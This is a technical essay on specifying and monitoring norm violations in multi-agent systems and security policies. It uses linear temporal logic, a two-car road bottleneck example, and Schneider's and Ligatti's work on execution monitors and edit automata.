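# Why a norm violation can depend on a whole sequence of events: semantic and syntactic specification

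## Events, sequences and two ways to specify a violation

In the study of multi-agent systems, a norm is a standard of behaviour that agents are able to break. The agents may be programs, robots or people acting in a shared environment, and designers use norms to keep order without scripting what each agent does. A norm must be written precisely enough for a machine to check. The simplest way is to list forbidden events, which is adequate for some norms. For others, the same event can be harmless or a violation depending on what came before it, and sometimes on what comes after. These norms can be specified by dividing all possible sequences of events into compliant and violating ones.

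In a written examination, one bell starts the writing time and a second bell ends it. Suppose a candidate writes one line after the first bell and another after the second. The two acts are physically alike, but only the second breaks the rules. A list of forbidden events cannot express this rule, because including "write" would forbid candidates from writing during the examination, and leaving it out would allow them to continue after the second bell.

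The bells and the lines of writing are events, or observable occurrences in the system. Between events the system is in some state (the candidate seated, the page half full). A run is one complete sequence of events, or of the states they lead through, and it is infinite if the system never stops. The history is the finite part of the run that has happened so far. The history start, write, stop, write contains a violation, although its first two events alone do not. Formally, the norm "no writing after the second bell" is the set of all runs in which no write follows a stop, and every run outside that set is a violation.

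*Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), describes two kinds of enforcement. Regimentation makes the violation impossible. For example, examination software can lock the text field when time is up, or discard anything typed after that. Sanctioning lets the candidate keep writing and responds afterwards, for instance by deducting marks. Regimentation takes away much of the agents' autonomy, whereas sanctioning preserves it but works only where the system can observe the offending act, just as speeding fines require someone to measure speed. For both, the enforcer first needs to know which runs are violations.

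### The violation atom

An early formal device for marking violations contains no sequence at all. It comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, where Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently proposed to define "obligatory" with the help of one special sentence letter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out, Kanger's letter was d, for "all normative demands are met", and his definition was

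O p = □(d → p),

where □ means "necessarily": p is obligatory if meeting all demands requires p. Anderson started from the opposite letter, s, which initially stood for something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". His definition was

O p = □(¬p → s),

so that p is obligatory if its absence necessarily brings the sanction. Read s as "not d" and the two definitions are contrapositives of each other. Each author also needed an axiom to keep the letter from trivialising the logic: it must be possible that all demands are met or, in Anderson's version, not necessary that the sanction falls due. In a system of 1967 Anderson used a constant V, which Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson’s Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, glosses as "the violation" or "the bad thing". "A is obligatory" became ¬A → V, with a stricter "relevant" implication in place of the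 box.

Kanger's and Anderson's definitions apply to propositions, which are true or false, and not explicitly to events. Later work extended the idea to events using dynamic logic, a logic of what holds after an action has run. As *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) recounts, an action in this approach is forbidden if it would lead to a violation. This is written F(a) = [a]V, meaning that V holds after every execution of a. Writing one such rule for each bad action, with no conditions, gives an event-based specification, a list of events that are violations whenever they occur. An event-based specification is enough for a norm such as "No telephones in the examination hall".

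The atom records that something has gone wrong but does not specify what pattern of events makes it true. Mellema and Dignum point out that if a world either is or is not "in violation", the logic cannot represent recurring norms or repeated violations. Labelling each violation with the number of the norm it breaks distinguishes violations of different norms, but two breaches of the same norm are still recorded as one. A later version in temporal logic could not handle a repeated obligation such as paying rent, because its definition ruled out any violation once the agent had performed the required action, so one month's payment would count for every month. Mellema and Dignum instead index each violation by the agent, the norm, the time at which the violation occurred and the time from which the conduct counted as a violation.

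With those indices, they can describe a norm against littering in a plaza. The norm applies from when an agent enters the plaza until it leaves. Throwing rubbish on the ground violates the norm, and picking it up repairs the violation. The violation activates a second norm, which requires the agent to make the repair within a few time steps or be fined. "Drop" and "pick up" would be easy to put on a list of events, but the fine depends on whether a drop is followed by a pick-up within the time limit, which is a fact about a stretch of the run.

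### States, actions and paths

Alechina and her co-authors sort norms by whether a state, an action or a path violates them. They use transition systems, which are graphs whose vertices are states and whose edges are the possible steps between them. Each state is labelled with the atomic propositions true in it, and the edges may be labelled with action names. A path is a sequence of states in which each step follows an edge. A run is a maximal path from the initial state.

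State-based norms classify the vertices. For example, a car must not stand in a certain place or must have insurance, and no more than eight people may be in a lift at once. Designers often write such norms as "counts-as" rules, which derive from Anderson's atom. In a library, the facts that an agent has borrowed book *a* and that the book is late may together count as violation number 1, and a further rule then imposes a fine for that violation. A different atom marks violations that the system is to prevent.

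Action-based norms classify the edges. In one of Alechina and colleagues' examples, a norm forbids more than three schoolchildren from entering a shop together. Entering in a larger group violates the norm, regardless of the state of the shop afterwards.

Path-based norms, which they also call behaviour-based, classify whole paths. Their main case is the conditional norm, an obligation or prohibition that starts when some condition holds and stays in force until the agent fulfils it, violates it or reaches a deadline. They observe that a state in the graph is not enough to tell whether such a norm has been violated there, because several paths may lead to that state and the answer depends on which one did. A photograph of the examination hall has the same limitation, since a pen touching paper looks the same before and after the second bell.

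If the designer adds the proposition "the second bell has rung" to the description of each state, the examination norm can be specified without paths. It forbids the writing edges that leave a state where the proposition is true. Where a norm falls in the three-way classification therefore depends on the model of the system, and a richer model can move it to another class. A norm can always be moved in this way if the history so far settles whether it has been violated. One can unfold the graph into a tree in which every node is a distinct history, and the norm then becomes a set of bad nodes. The resulting model has infinitely many states, most of which differ only in ways irrelevant to the norm. Recording the past does not help with a norm under which a later event decides whether an earlier one was a violation.

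A norm therefore "depends on the sequence" only relative to a fixed set of events and states. If the events are start, write and stop, and there is no clock, the examination norm depends on the sequence.

### Semantic and syntactic specification

The class of a norm is separate from how the norm is specified. Alechina and colleagues call a specification semantic if it identifies the violating states, transitions or runs directly on a formal model of the system. They call it syntactic if it is an expression in a formal language, such as a formula of temporal logic, and the violations are whatever satisfies the expression (or fails to, depending on the convention). They note in a footnote that this distinction is often blurred, because the model itself is usually described in a formal language too. They also mention norms written as constructs of a programming language, where the rules for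 executing the program ultimately determine what counts as a violation.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) gives a purely semantic treatment of sequences, in which Viol(M, n) denotes the set of paths through a model M that violate the norm n. This makes some operations easy. For example, the set of paths that violate at least one of several norms is the union of the sets for each norm. The definition doesn't require choosing a language in which to write n.

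A violation can be specified semantically or syntactically, and it can depend on one event or a whole sequence. These choices are independent, and all four combinations occur. In the table, G is the temporal operator "always" and ¬ means "not".

| | A single event is the violation | The sequence is the violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** (a set, given on a model) | the set of all transitions labelled "telephone" | the set of all runs in which a write comes after a stop |
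| **Syntactic** (an expression in a formal language) | G ¬telephone | G(stop → G ¬write) |

People tend to forget the lower right cell. A formula is a finite string of symbols, but it can describe an ordering of events over an arbitrarily long run. Conversely, the upper left cell holds a set that is formally defined on a model but only lists one forbidden action.

Some people use the terms more loosely and combine the two choices. They call a check "syntactic" when it matches a fixed event, like a filter that blocks one particular command wherever it appears, and "semantic" when the norm is a set of violating sequences. Used this way, the words name the columns of the table, not its rows. Formulas can describe sequences too, and the standard language for this is linear temporal logic. The looser usage is harmless as long as nobody confuses the two senses and concludes otherwise.

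### Linear temporal logic on four events

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A formula is true or false at a position on a run:

- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at the following position.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at this or some later position, and φ is true at every position from here up to, but not including, that one.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true here or at some later position.
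- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true here and at every later position.

Only the first two operators are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first position. LTL atoms describe states, so an event is represented by an atom that is true in the state the event has just produced. Some of the work that Alechina and colleagues survey uses atoms of the form done(a, i), meaning "agent i has just performed action a".

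The examination run is start, write, stop, write, followed by infinitely many steps in which nothing happens, because the definitions require an infinite run. The table shows which formulas are true at each of the first four positions.

| Formula | 1: start | 2: write | 3: stop | 4: write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X write | true | false | true | false |
| F stop | true | true | true | false |
| G ¬start | false | true | true | true |
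| ¬stop U write | true | true | false | true |
| G(stop → G ¬write) | false | false | false | true |
| write ∧ (true S stop) | false | false | false | true |

In the fourth row, the formula is true at position 2 because a write happens there, which is enough to satisfy "until". It is false at position 3 because a stop occurs before the next write, which is one step away.

The fifth row is the examination norm, "after any stop, no write ever". It is false at position 1, so the run violates the norm. The sixth row uses a past operator, S for "since". φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at this or some earlier position and φ has been true at every position after that one. The formula in the table means "a write now, and a stop at some time before". It is false at the first write and true at the second, so it identifies the event that violates the norm, whereas the fifth formula shows only that the run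 violates it. Alechina and colleagues write the violation of a conditional norm in this second style and note that the result depends only on the history up to that position. Past operators are convenient, but according to the same survey they add nothing to what the logic can express.

A designer can specify either the compliant runs or the violating ones to the same effect, because each formula is the negation of the other. Here the violating runs satisfy F(stop ∧ F write).

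The rule that nobody may write before the first bell can be expressed as (¬write U start) ∨ G ¬write. The simpler formula ¬write U start is wrong because "until" requires the bell to ring eventually. If the examination is cancelled and no bell rings, that formula is false, so even candidates who stayed at home count as violating the rule. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), on learning normative behaviour, makes a similar distinction between "not yet fulfilled" and "violated" when it defines a "before" norm over trajectories. If the second behaviour is active at some moment and the first was not active at any earlier moment, the norm is violated, whatever follows. A trajectory that neither fulfils nor violates the norm is in a neutral state, and the learner gets informative feedback as soon as that changes.

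Real logs are finite, and LTL can be evaluated on them too. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) defines a trace as a finite sequence of states. It relies on an earlier result that LTL can express the violation conditions of conditional norms, and that checking them on a finite trace takes time proportional to the trace's length. For these norms, then, checking sequences instead of single events takes little extra computation.

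### Most sets of runs have no formula

If a norm is a set of runs, then some norms have no LTL formula. A counting argument shows this without any detailed knowledge of LTL.

Every formula is a finite string over a finite alphabet (atoms can carry numbers if there are many of them). There are finitely many strings of each length, so one can list all formulas as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, which means they are countable. Now let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be different runs, where rᵢ is the run in which the candidate writes only at step i. Let D be the set of those runs rᵢ that do *not* satisfy φᵢ. No formula describes D, because each φᵢ is true of rᵢ exactly when rᵢ is not in D, and the list contains every formula.

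This is Cantor's diagonal argument. The sets of runs are uncountable, so no list can contain them all, but the sets that have a formula can be listed. Removing those countably many sets leaves an uncountable collection of the same size as before. In that sense, nearly every set of runs lacks a formula. The same is true of sets of finite histories, because there are only countably many finite histories but uncountably many sets of them.

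On its own, this argument should not worry someone who writes norms very much, because it is not specific to LTL. It applies equally to automata, computer programs and English sentences, which are also finite strings. Most of the norms that no formula can express are ones that nobody could state in any language, let alone announce to the agents who are supposed to follow them. Alechina and colleagues point out that even when a designer specifies a norm semantically, by giving the set of violating runs directly, a program that checks for violations needs a finite representation of that set, such as an automaton or a regular expression.

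In the examination example, the regular expression for violating histories is "anything, then stop, then anything, then write, then anything". The automaton has three states: before the stop, after the stop, and violated. A stop moves it from the first to the second, and a write moves it from the second to the third. In all other cases the state stays the same.

The choice among finite descriptions matters because some can express norms that others cannot. Suppose an invigilator must walk the aisle at every second time step and may do as he likes at the steps in between. An automaton for this norm needs two states that alternate and a third for the violation. But no formula over the atom "walks" in LTL, the standard language, describes it. The formula "he walks now, and whenever he walks he walks again two steps later" is too strict, because a single voluntary walk at an in-between step would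 commit him to walking at every later in-between step.

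## Two cars at a road bottleneck

Two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this example to ask when a monitor is good enough for a norm. A monitor is a mechanism that observes a run and reports violations. Under their norm, the car from the right has priority when the cars are on opposite sides of the bottleneck, and the two cars may never be on the bottleneck at the same time.

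Most earlier work on norms for software agents assumed perfect monitors, which would detect at every moment whether each car is before, on or past the bottleneck. Bulling and colleagues find this unrealistic. A real device might register only that the right car has arrived, or that some car is on the bottleneck. Whether that is enough to identify a violation depends on the norm.

### Nine states

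Each car is in front of the bottleneck (position 1), on it (position 2) or past it (position 3). A state is a pair of positions with the left car first, which gives nine states.

| | Right car in front | Right car on it | Right car past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left car in front** | (1,1) both waiting | (1,2) right car crossing, left car waiting | (1,3) right car through, left car waiting |
| **Left car on it** | (2,1) left car crossing, right car waiting | (2,2) both on the bottleneck | (2,3) left car crossing, right car through |
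| **Left car past it** | (3,1) left car through, right car waiting | (3,2) left car through, right car crossing | (3,3) both through |

Every run starts in (1,1). At each step, each car either waits or moves forward one position, and both may move at once. In the table, a run therefore stays in its cell or moves right, down, or diagonally down and to the right. Because the cars cannot reverse, a run never returns to a cell it has left.

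Compare two runs that both end in (3,3) and stay there:

- (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3), …
- (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3), …

The two runs contain the same four events in different orders: the right car enters, the right car leaves, the left car enters, and the left car leaves. The first run complies with the norm, and the second violates it because the left car sets off while the right car is waiting opposite. A list of forbidden events can't distinguish the two runs, since any event on the list occurs either in both or in neither.

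The left car can enter the bottleneck in five ways. It complies with the norm if it enters just as the right car leaves or after the right car has left. It violates the norm if it enters while the right car waits in front of the bottleneck, together with the right car, or while the right car is on the bottleneck and stays there. Every violating run contains one of these three steps. The right car can also misbehave by driving onto the bottleneck when the left car is already there, but only after the left car has ignored the right car's priority.

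The norm does not require either car to drive, so a run in which both cars wait forever is compliant. If the right car breaks down in front of the bottleneck, the left car also has to wait forever.

Bulling and colleagues treat this norm, like the examination norm, as a set N of compliant runs, and they leave open where such a set comes from. It might be a written specification, a habit that emerged among the agents or a compromise between conflicting norms. Besides this semantic specification they give a syntactic one, in LTL. If L1, L2 and L3 stand for the three positions of the left car and R1, R2 and R3 for those of the right car, the norm's formula is

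χ = G((L1 ∧ R1) → ¬X L2) ∧ G(¬L2 ∨ ¬R2).

The first half is the priority rule that, whenever both cars are waiting, the left car is not on the bottleneck in the next state. The second half rules out (2,2). N is the set of runs that satisfy χ.

### Monitors as functions on runs

In this framework, a monitor is a function m that assigns to each run r the set m(r) of runs consistent with what the monitor observes. This set contains only r if the monitor is ideal, and every run of the system if the monitor observes nothing. Real monitors usually lie in between.

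The verdict depends on what the runs in m(r) have in common. If all of them violate the norm, the monitor reports a violation. If all of them comply, it reports compliance. If some violate and some comply, the result is what Bulling and colleagues call indifference, and the monitor has settled nothing. They then define three properties of a monitor relative to a norm:

- It is sound if every run on which it reports a violation really is a violation.
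- It is complete if it reports a violation on every run that is one.
- It is sufficient if it is both sound and complete.

One example has three states, q0, q1 and q2, and a norm that forbids ever visiting q2. The monitor observes only the first step after the start in q0. If that step leads to q2, every run in m(r) violates the norm, and the monitor correctly reports a violation. If it leads to q1, the monitor reports nothing, whether or not the run visits q2 later. The monitor is therefore sound, but it is not complete because it misses these later violations.

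A roadside camera is an unsound monitor if its installer has swapped the labels of the two cars. When the right car correctly goes first, the camera records the left car going first and reports a violation that never happened. This error is possible because the true run is missing from m(r). Bulling and colleagues call a monitor correct if m(r) always contains the true run. Every correct monitor is sound, because if all the runs in m(r) are violations and the true run is one of them, then the true run is a violation.

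They call it a "false negative" when the monitor reports a violation on a compliant run, and a "false positive" when it reports compliance on a violating run. People who think of a violation report as an alarm use these terms the other way round, so the names can mislead.

### A state monitor and three transition monitors

Bulling and colleagues build their monitors from LTL formulas. The monitor for a formula ξ detects only whether a run satisfies ξ. If a run r satisfies ξ, m(r) consists of all the runs that satisfy ξ; otherwise, it consists of all the runs that don't. Since r itself is always in m(r), every such monitor is sound for every norm, but it may not be complete.

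The formulas have the restricted form G(condition → property) because a monitor can often check a property only under certain conditions. For example, a speed camera can measure a car's speed when the car is in front of it, but may not show whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. At the bottleneck, the conditions are the positions of the left car and the properties are the positions of the right car.

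The first monitor uses the formula G(L3 → R3), which holds if the right car is past the bottleneck whenever the left car is. It is a state monitor because it checks one state at a time. A run fails the formula only if it passes through (3,1) or (3,2), where the left car has got through first. Neither state can be reached without a violation, so every run that fails the formula is a violation, and the monitor reports it.

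The monitor misses the run (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), …, in which both cars enter and leave the bottleneck together. The left car is never past the bottleneck without the right car, so the run satisfies the formula, and the monitor cannot distinguish it from the many compliant runs that also satisfy it. The monitor also misses a run in which the left car takes the right car's priority and then breaks down on the bottleneck, because the condition L3 never becomes true.

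The other three are transition monitors, whose formulas look at a state and its successor:

- ξ₁ = G((L1 ∧ X L2) → (R1 ∧ X R1)): whenever the left car enters, the right car is in front of the bottleneck and stays there.
- ξ₂ = G((L1 ∧ X L2) → (R2 ∧ X R2)): whenever the left car enters, the right car is on the bottleneck and stays there.
- ξ₃ = G((L1 ∧ X L2) → (R1 ∧ X R2)): whenever the left car enters, the right car enters too.

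Each formula describes one of the three ways the left car can break the norm. Since the left car enters at most once, every run belongs to exactly one row of the following table.

| What the left car does | ξ₁ | ξ₂ | ξ₃ | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters while the right car waits in front | true | false | false | violated |
| Enters while the right car stays on the bottleneck | false | true | false | violated |
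| Enters together with the right car | false | false | true | violated |
| Enters as the right car leaves | false | false | false | complied with |
| Enters after the right car has left | false | false | false | complied with |
| Never enters | true | true | true | complied with |

The last row is true throughout because an "if" whose condition never holds is true automatically.

None of the three monitors is complete, as the run in which both cars enter together shows. The first monitor detects that ξ₁ is false, which leaves open every row where ξ₁ is false, and two of those rows comply. The second monitor has the same problem. The third detects that ξ₃ is true, which leaves open two rows, the run's own and the last one, where the left car never enters, and one of these violates the norm while the other complies.

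Bulling and colleagues explain the example a little differently, saying that each monitor detects its own kind of violation. That is right if the left car always enters eventually, because the last row then disappears. But their model lets a car wait at any step, even forever. With the last row included, no monitor on its own reports a violation.

Combining monitors means intersecting their sets, so a run remains possible only if every monitor leaves it open. For the run in which both cars enter together, the first monitor leaves open rows two to five, the second rows one, three, four and five, and the third rows three and six. Only row three is in all three sets, and every run in it is a violation. The combined monitor detects the other two kinds of violation in the same way, so it is complete. It is also sound, because the intersection always contains the true run. It is sufficient whether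 or not a car may wait forever.

This analysis concerns complete, infinite runs. An observer could not establish at any finite moment that the left car will never enter. This is not a problem here, because a violation happens at the step when the left car enters, and that step also determines which row applies. Bulling and colleagues suggest a version for finite runs, with a third truth value, as future work.

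### Why combining adds power

A monitor built from one formula divides the runs into two classes, those that satisfy the formula and those that do not. Combining n monitors can produce up to 2ⁿ classes. The three transition monitors could therefore produce eight, but they produce five because only five patterns of true and false occur in the table. A combined monitor is sufficient exactly when no class contains both a violating run and a compliant one.

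A monitor for the conjunction ξ₁ ∧ ξ₂ ∧ ξ₃ does not achieve the same thing as the three monitors, because it gives one answer instead of three. The conjunction is true only in the last row of the table, so its monitor puts all three kinds of violation in the same class as two kinds of compliant run.

Bulling and colleagues make the same point with a smaller system. Its four runs differ in whether each of two propositions is true from the second state onwards, and the norm requires exactly one of them to be true in the second state. Observing only one proposition cannot show whether a run violates the norm, because either value is compatible with both compliance and violation. Observing both identifies the run. A monitor for their conjunction detects the violation where both are true, but it cannot distinguish the violation where both are false from the two compliant runs.

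If a monitor can use any formula, one monitor is always enough. The monitor for χ itself is sufficient for the norm χ, since it separates the compliant runs from the violating ones. Bulling and colleagues prove that, unless every run satisfies the norm or every run violates it, a single monitor is sufficient only if its formula is equivalent, on the runs of the system, to the norm or to its negation. A complicated norm therefore usually needs a complicated monitor if only one is used. Combining monitors lets a designer use simple ones, each of which may be too weak by itself.

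The intersection assumes that somebody collects every monitor's observations, and that this uses no resources. Bulling and colleagues leave resource use to later work, and Catta, Ferrando and Malvone (2025) address it in *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*. In their smart home, one monitor in the kitchen can observe whether the gas valve is open, and another whether the tenants are asleep. The norm is that the valve must never be open while they sleep, so neither monitor can check it alone. Messages take time and bandwidth, and each monitor has a limited budget, so the monitors exchange observations by agreement and only when a computed strategy shows that the exchange fits their budgets. In the paper's case study, this sharing led to more conclusive verdicts than existing approaches did. If better observation is impossible or takes too many resources, a designer can instead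 weaken the norm until the available monitor is good enough for it, as Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) propose in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*.

### How hard it is to check a monitor

For the bottleneck, a six-row table is enough to determine whether the combined monitor is sufficient. The general problem is to decide, given a transition system, a norm in LTL and a set of monitor formulas, whether the combined monitor is sufficient for the norm on that system. Bulling and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

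A problem belongs to the class PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with input size, though the running time may grow exponentially. The problem is PSPACE-complete if, in addition, every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it. A fast algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in PSPACE. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist, although nobody has proved that it doesn't.

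The memory bound follows from the description of classes above. With n formulas there are at most 2ⁿ patterns of true and false. A program can take one pattern at a time and check whether both a violating run and a compliant run have it. If both do, the monitor is not sufficient; otherwise, the program discards the pattern and tries the next. It may have to try exponentially many patterns, but it only needs to store one at a time.

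Bulling and colleagues show that deciding whether a monitor is sufficient is as hard as anything in PSPACE. They start from LTL model checking, the problem of deciding whether every run of a system satisfies a formula, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete. A monitor that observes nothing puts all runs in one class, so it is sufficient only if all runs comply with the norm or all of them violate it. Bulling and colleagues rule out the second case by adding a second copy of the system whose runs always comply. The monitor is then sufficient exactly when every run of the original system satisfies the formula, so checking sufficiency is at least as hard as model checking, even for a monitor that observes nothing.

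So checking a monitor is, in this worst-case sense, no harder than checking the system itself. The designer checks the monitor before the system starts, which adds nothing to the work of observing each run. The check is easy for small cases like the bottleneck but becomes hard with long formulas, many monitors and many agents. For example, two cars with three positions each have nine joint states, and ten such cars have 59,049.

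Bulling and colleagues consider a designer who has a stock of monitors and wants to know whether some selection from it is sufficient. Deciding this is also PSPACE-complete. If monitors cost nothing, the designer can test the whole stock, because an extra monitor can split classes but never merge them, so it cannot make a sufficient combination insufficient. The designer needs to choose among the monitors only when they cost something.

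### Two adjacent states

An observer who remembers only the previous state can check the bottleneck norm, because its second clause concerns single states and its first concerns a state and the one after it. In the classification from the survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, the priority rule is an action-based norm because it forbids the two steps by which the left car leaves (1,1) for the bottleneck. This is the mildest form of dependence on a sequence. To tell whether the left car's entry violates the rule, an observer needs to know the state just before it, but nothing earlier.

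In the nine-state model, even the previous state is unnecessary for detecting a violation. Every violating run visits (2,1) or (2,2), and no compliant run visits either. The cars start in front of the bottleneck and cannot reverse, so if the left car is on the bottleneck while the right car is still in front of it, the left car must have set off from (1,1). On these runs, χ is therefore equivalent to G(L2 → R3), which means that whenever the left car is on the bottleneck, the right car is past it. This is a formula for a state monitor, built from the same conditions and properties as the others, and it is sufficient by itself. The three transition monitors illustrate well how monitors can be combined, but they are not needed for this road.

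Whether the norm has been violated again depends on earlier events if the model is changed slightly to let the right car arrive late. The right car then has an extra position 0, meaning "not yet there". The left car can now enter the bottleneck while nobody is waiting opposite, and the right car can arrive while the left car is crossing. This puts the system in (2,1) without a violation. If the left car instead reaches (2,1) from (1,1), it has broken the norm. A monitor therefore has to check the preceding state as well as the current one.

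Bulling and colleagues also define sequence monitors, which extend the same pattern to any fixed number of adjacent states. None of these monitors can capture the examination norm, "no writing after the second bell", if the states record only the current event. In one run, the first bell is followed by a long silence, the second bell, another long silence and a line of writing, and then nothing more happens. A second run is the same except that the writing and the second bell swap places. If the silences are longer than the stretch of states a monitor examines, both runs contain the same stretches. Only the first run violates the norm, but no combination of such monitors can tell the two apart.

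## Sending a message after reading a confidential file

A standard rule in computer security has the same form as the examination norm. A program may read confidential files and send messages over the network, but it may not send anything after reading such a file. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), suggests a rule of this kind for mobile code, meaning programs that arrive over a network and run on someone else's machine. Any message sent after a read might carry the file's contents, so the rule blocks them all, including messages that have nothing to do with the file. This is stricter than the rule's purpose requires, but it lets a mechanism check the rule without analysing what a message contains.

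In LTL the rule is G(read → G ¬send), and recognising a violation is no harder than in the examination. Schneider considers prevention, asking which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only observe a program and stop it.

### An automaton with two states

Schneider's automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. A read moves it to "file read", and any other event leaves it in the first state. In "file read", every event except a send leaves the state unchanged. "File read" has no edge for a send, and the automaton rejects a sequence as soon as the next event has no edge from the current state.

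The sequences "send, read" and "read, send" contain the same two events but get opposite verdicts:

| Sequence | Initial state | After event 1 | After event 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send, read | no file read | no file read | file read | accept |
| read, send | no file read | file read | no edge | reject |

To enforce the policy (the usual word for a norm in computer security), a mechanism simulates the automaton while the program runs. Before the program takes each step, the mechanism passes that step to the simulation. If the automaton has an edge for it, the program continues. Otherwise the mechanism terminates the program, and the message never leaves the machine. Events that would not change the automaton's state can bypass the simulation, which saves a lot of work. Before the first read, the mechanism needs to intercept only reads, and after that it needs to intercept only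 sends.

Schneider calls this kind of enforcement "execution monitoring". It includes firewalls and most access checks in operating systems. An execution monitor observes the steps of one execution and has no information about later steps or other executions the program could have produced.

### Histories that no continuation can repair

After the history "read, send", nothing the program does later can make the run compliant. A different rule, G(read → F log), requires the program to eventually write a log entry after every read. A program that has read a file and logged nothing has not complied yet, but it can still do so by writing the entry. Some monitors report this situation as a third verdict, "undecided".

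These two rules belong to two general classes of norms. Let N be the set of compliant runs, and let hτ be the run that starts with the history h and continues with τ.

- N is a safety property if every run outside N has a history h such that hτ is outside N for every τ. Some finite part of the run is already beyond repair.
- N is a liveness property if every history h has a continuation τ such that hτ is in N. No finite history is ever beyond repair.

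"No send after a read" is a safety property, and the logging rule is a liveness property. A norm that requires a program to log every read and never send after one combines the two and is itself neither. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every norm on single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

Whether a deadline is purely a safety property depends on whether stopping early counts as a violation. Suppose a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. Schneider treats time limits like this as safety properties, because the violation is complete once the limit has passed. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, find an element of liveness in the same rule. They consider only finite executions, and a program that ends eight steps after acquiring the resource, without releasing it, has broken the rule even though it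 could have complied by continuing and releasing the resource at the ninth step.

### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Suppose a monitor that can only halt the program has to enforce the logging rule, and the program is about to read a file. If the monitor allows the read, the program may end before logging it, which violates the rule. If the monitor halts the program first, it may cut off a run that would have logged the read. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves more generally that an enforcer that never lets a violation through and never alters a compliant sequence exists only for policies under which every beginning of a compliant sequence is itself compliant. A finite automaton can still recognise violations of the logging rule in a completed sequence, so a norm that is easy to check afterwards can be impossible to enforce while the system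 runs.

Schneider derives his result from three facts about execution monitors. A monitor checks each run by itself, so the norm has to be a condition on single runs. It has no information about the future, so it has to prevent any history that would be a violation if the program stopped there, even if some continuation would comply. And it can reject a run only after finitely many steps. A norm that can be enforced within these limits is a safety property.

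In one of his examples, once a customer has paid, a service provider may do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this by halting the provider when it first tries to do anything else. But the customer wants a guarantee of service after payment, which the monitor cannot provide because the provider can stop.

However, some safety properties cannot be enforced by any execution monitor. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a certain number of seconds. The monitor can halt the program as the limit approaches, but time keeps passing, so it cannot prevent the violation. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead of seconds, halting the program is enough.

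Another obstacle is computability. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider policies under which a forbidden sequence stays forbidden however it continues. They prove that a monitor can stop every forbidden sequence and no permitted ones if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are forbidden. Without such an algorithm, any monitor that stops every violation also blocks infinitely many permitted sequences. The two-state automaton is such an algorithm for "no send after a read", so this policy avoids the problem.

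### Suppressing and inserting events

Halting the program is a drastic response, and real mechanisms often do something milder. Ligatti and his co-authors treat a monitor as an editor, which turns the sequence of events a program attempts into the sequence that takes place. They impose two requirements. Soundness means that the resulting sequence always complies with the policy, and transparency means that a sequence which complied already keeps its meaning. (The bottleneck monitors were sound in another sense, which concerned their reports.) They compare four kinds of editor:

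| Monitor | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | halt the program | It halts a program that attempts to send after a read. |
| Suppression automaton | halt the program or drop single events | Users must authenticate when they log in. The monitor drops an unauthenticated login, which makes no difference if an authenticated one follows. |
| Insertion automaton | halt the program or add events | Cable-car passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having done so, the monitor adds the showing of the ticket, which is harmless if the passenger shows it again later. |
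| Edit automaton | all of these | Anyone who takes apples must pay for them. The monitor holds back whichever event comes first and releases both when the other follows. |

The cable-car monitor works only if it can make a passenger show a ticket. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge such limits, noting for example that a monitor may be unable to insert an event that requires a password it does not have.

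On finite sequences, an edit automaton can enforce any computable policy on single runs, including policies that are not safety properties. It withholds all events until the sequence so far complies, then releases them together. Under the logging rule, it would withhold the read until the program tried to write the log entry. But a program usually needs a file's contents before it can do anything else, so if the automaton withholds the read, the program keeps waiting and never reaches the log entry.

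Ligatti and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards of enforcement. Effective enforcement allows delays and rearrangements as long as the result is equivalent to the original. Precise enforcement requires every event of a compliant sequence to go through before the next one arrives, which is usually the right standard for interactive programs. If a program may attempt events in any order, all four kinds of monitor precisely enforce the safety properties and nothing else. This is because when a history violates the policy but has a compliant continuation, the monitor must change something in that history, since the program might end there. The longer, compliant sequence can then no longer go through event by event. The extra power of edit automata over such programs therefore comes from their ability to delay events.

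A monitor can enforce "no send after a read" without suppression. Suppression is still useful in practice because it lets the monitor drop the message while the program continues.

Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), call the buffering of events unrealistic and instead use an enforcer that can cause events without waiting for the program to act. They divide events into those the enforcer can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. Suppose the logging rule requires a log entry within thirty seconds of each read. The enforcer records an obligation at every read, and if the program has not written the entry when the limit approaches, the enforcer writes it. This works even if the enforcer cannot block reads, as long as it can write log entries. A monitor that could only halt the program could not enforce this rule, because halting does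 not produce a log entry and the clock continues to run. Their tool, EnfGuard, is built on this principle. It supported all the policies in their six benchmarks and reached maximum rates of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second.

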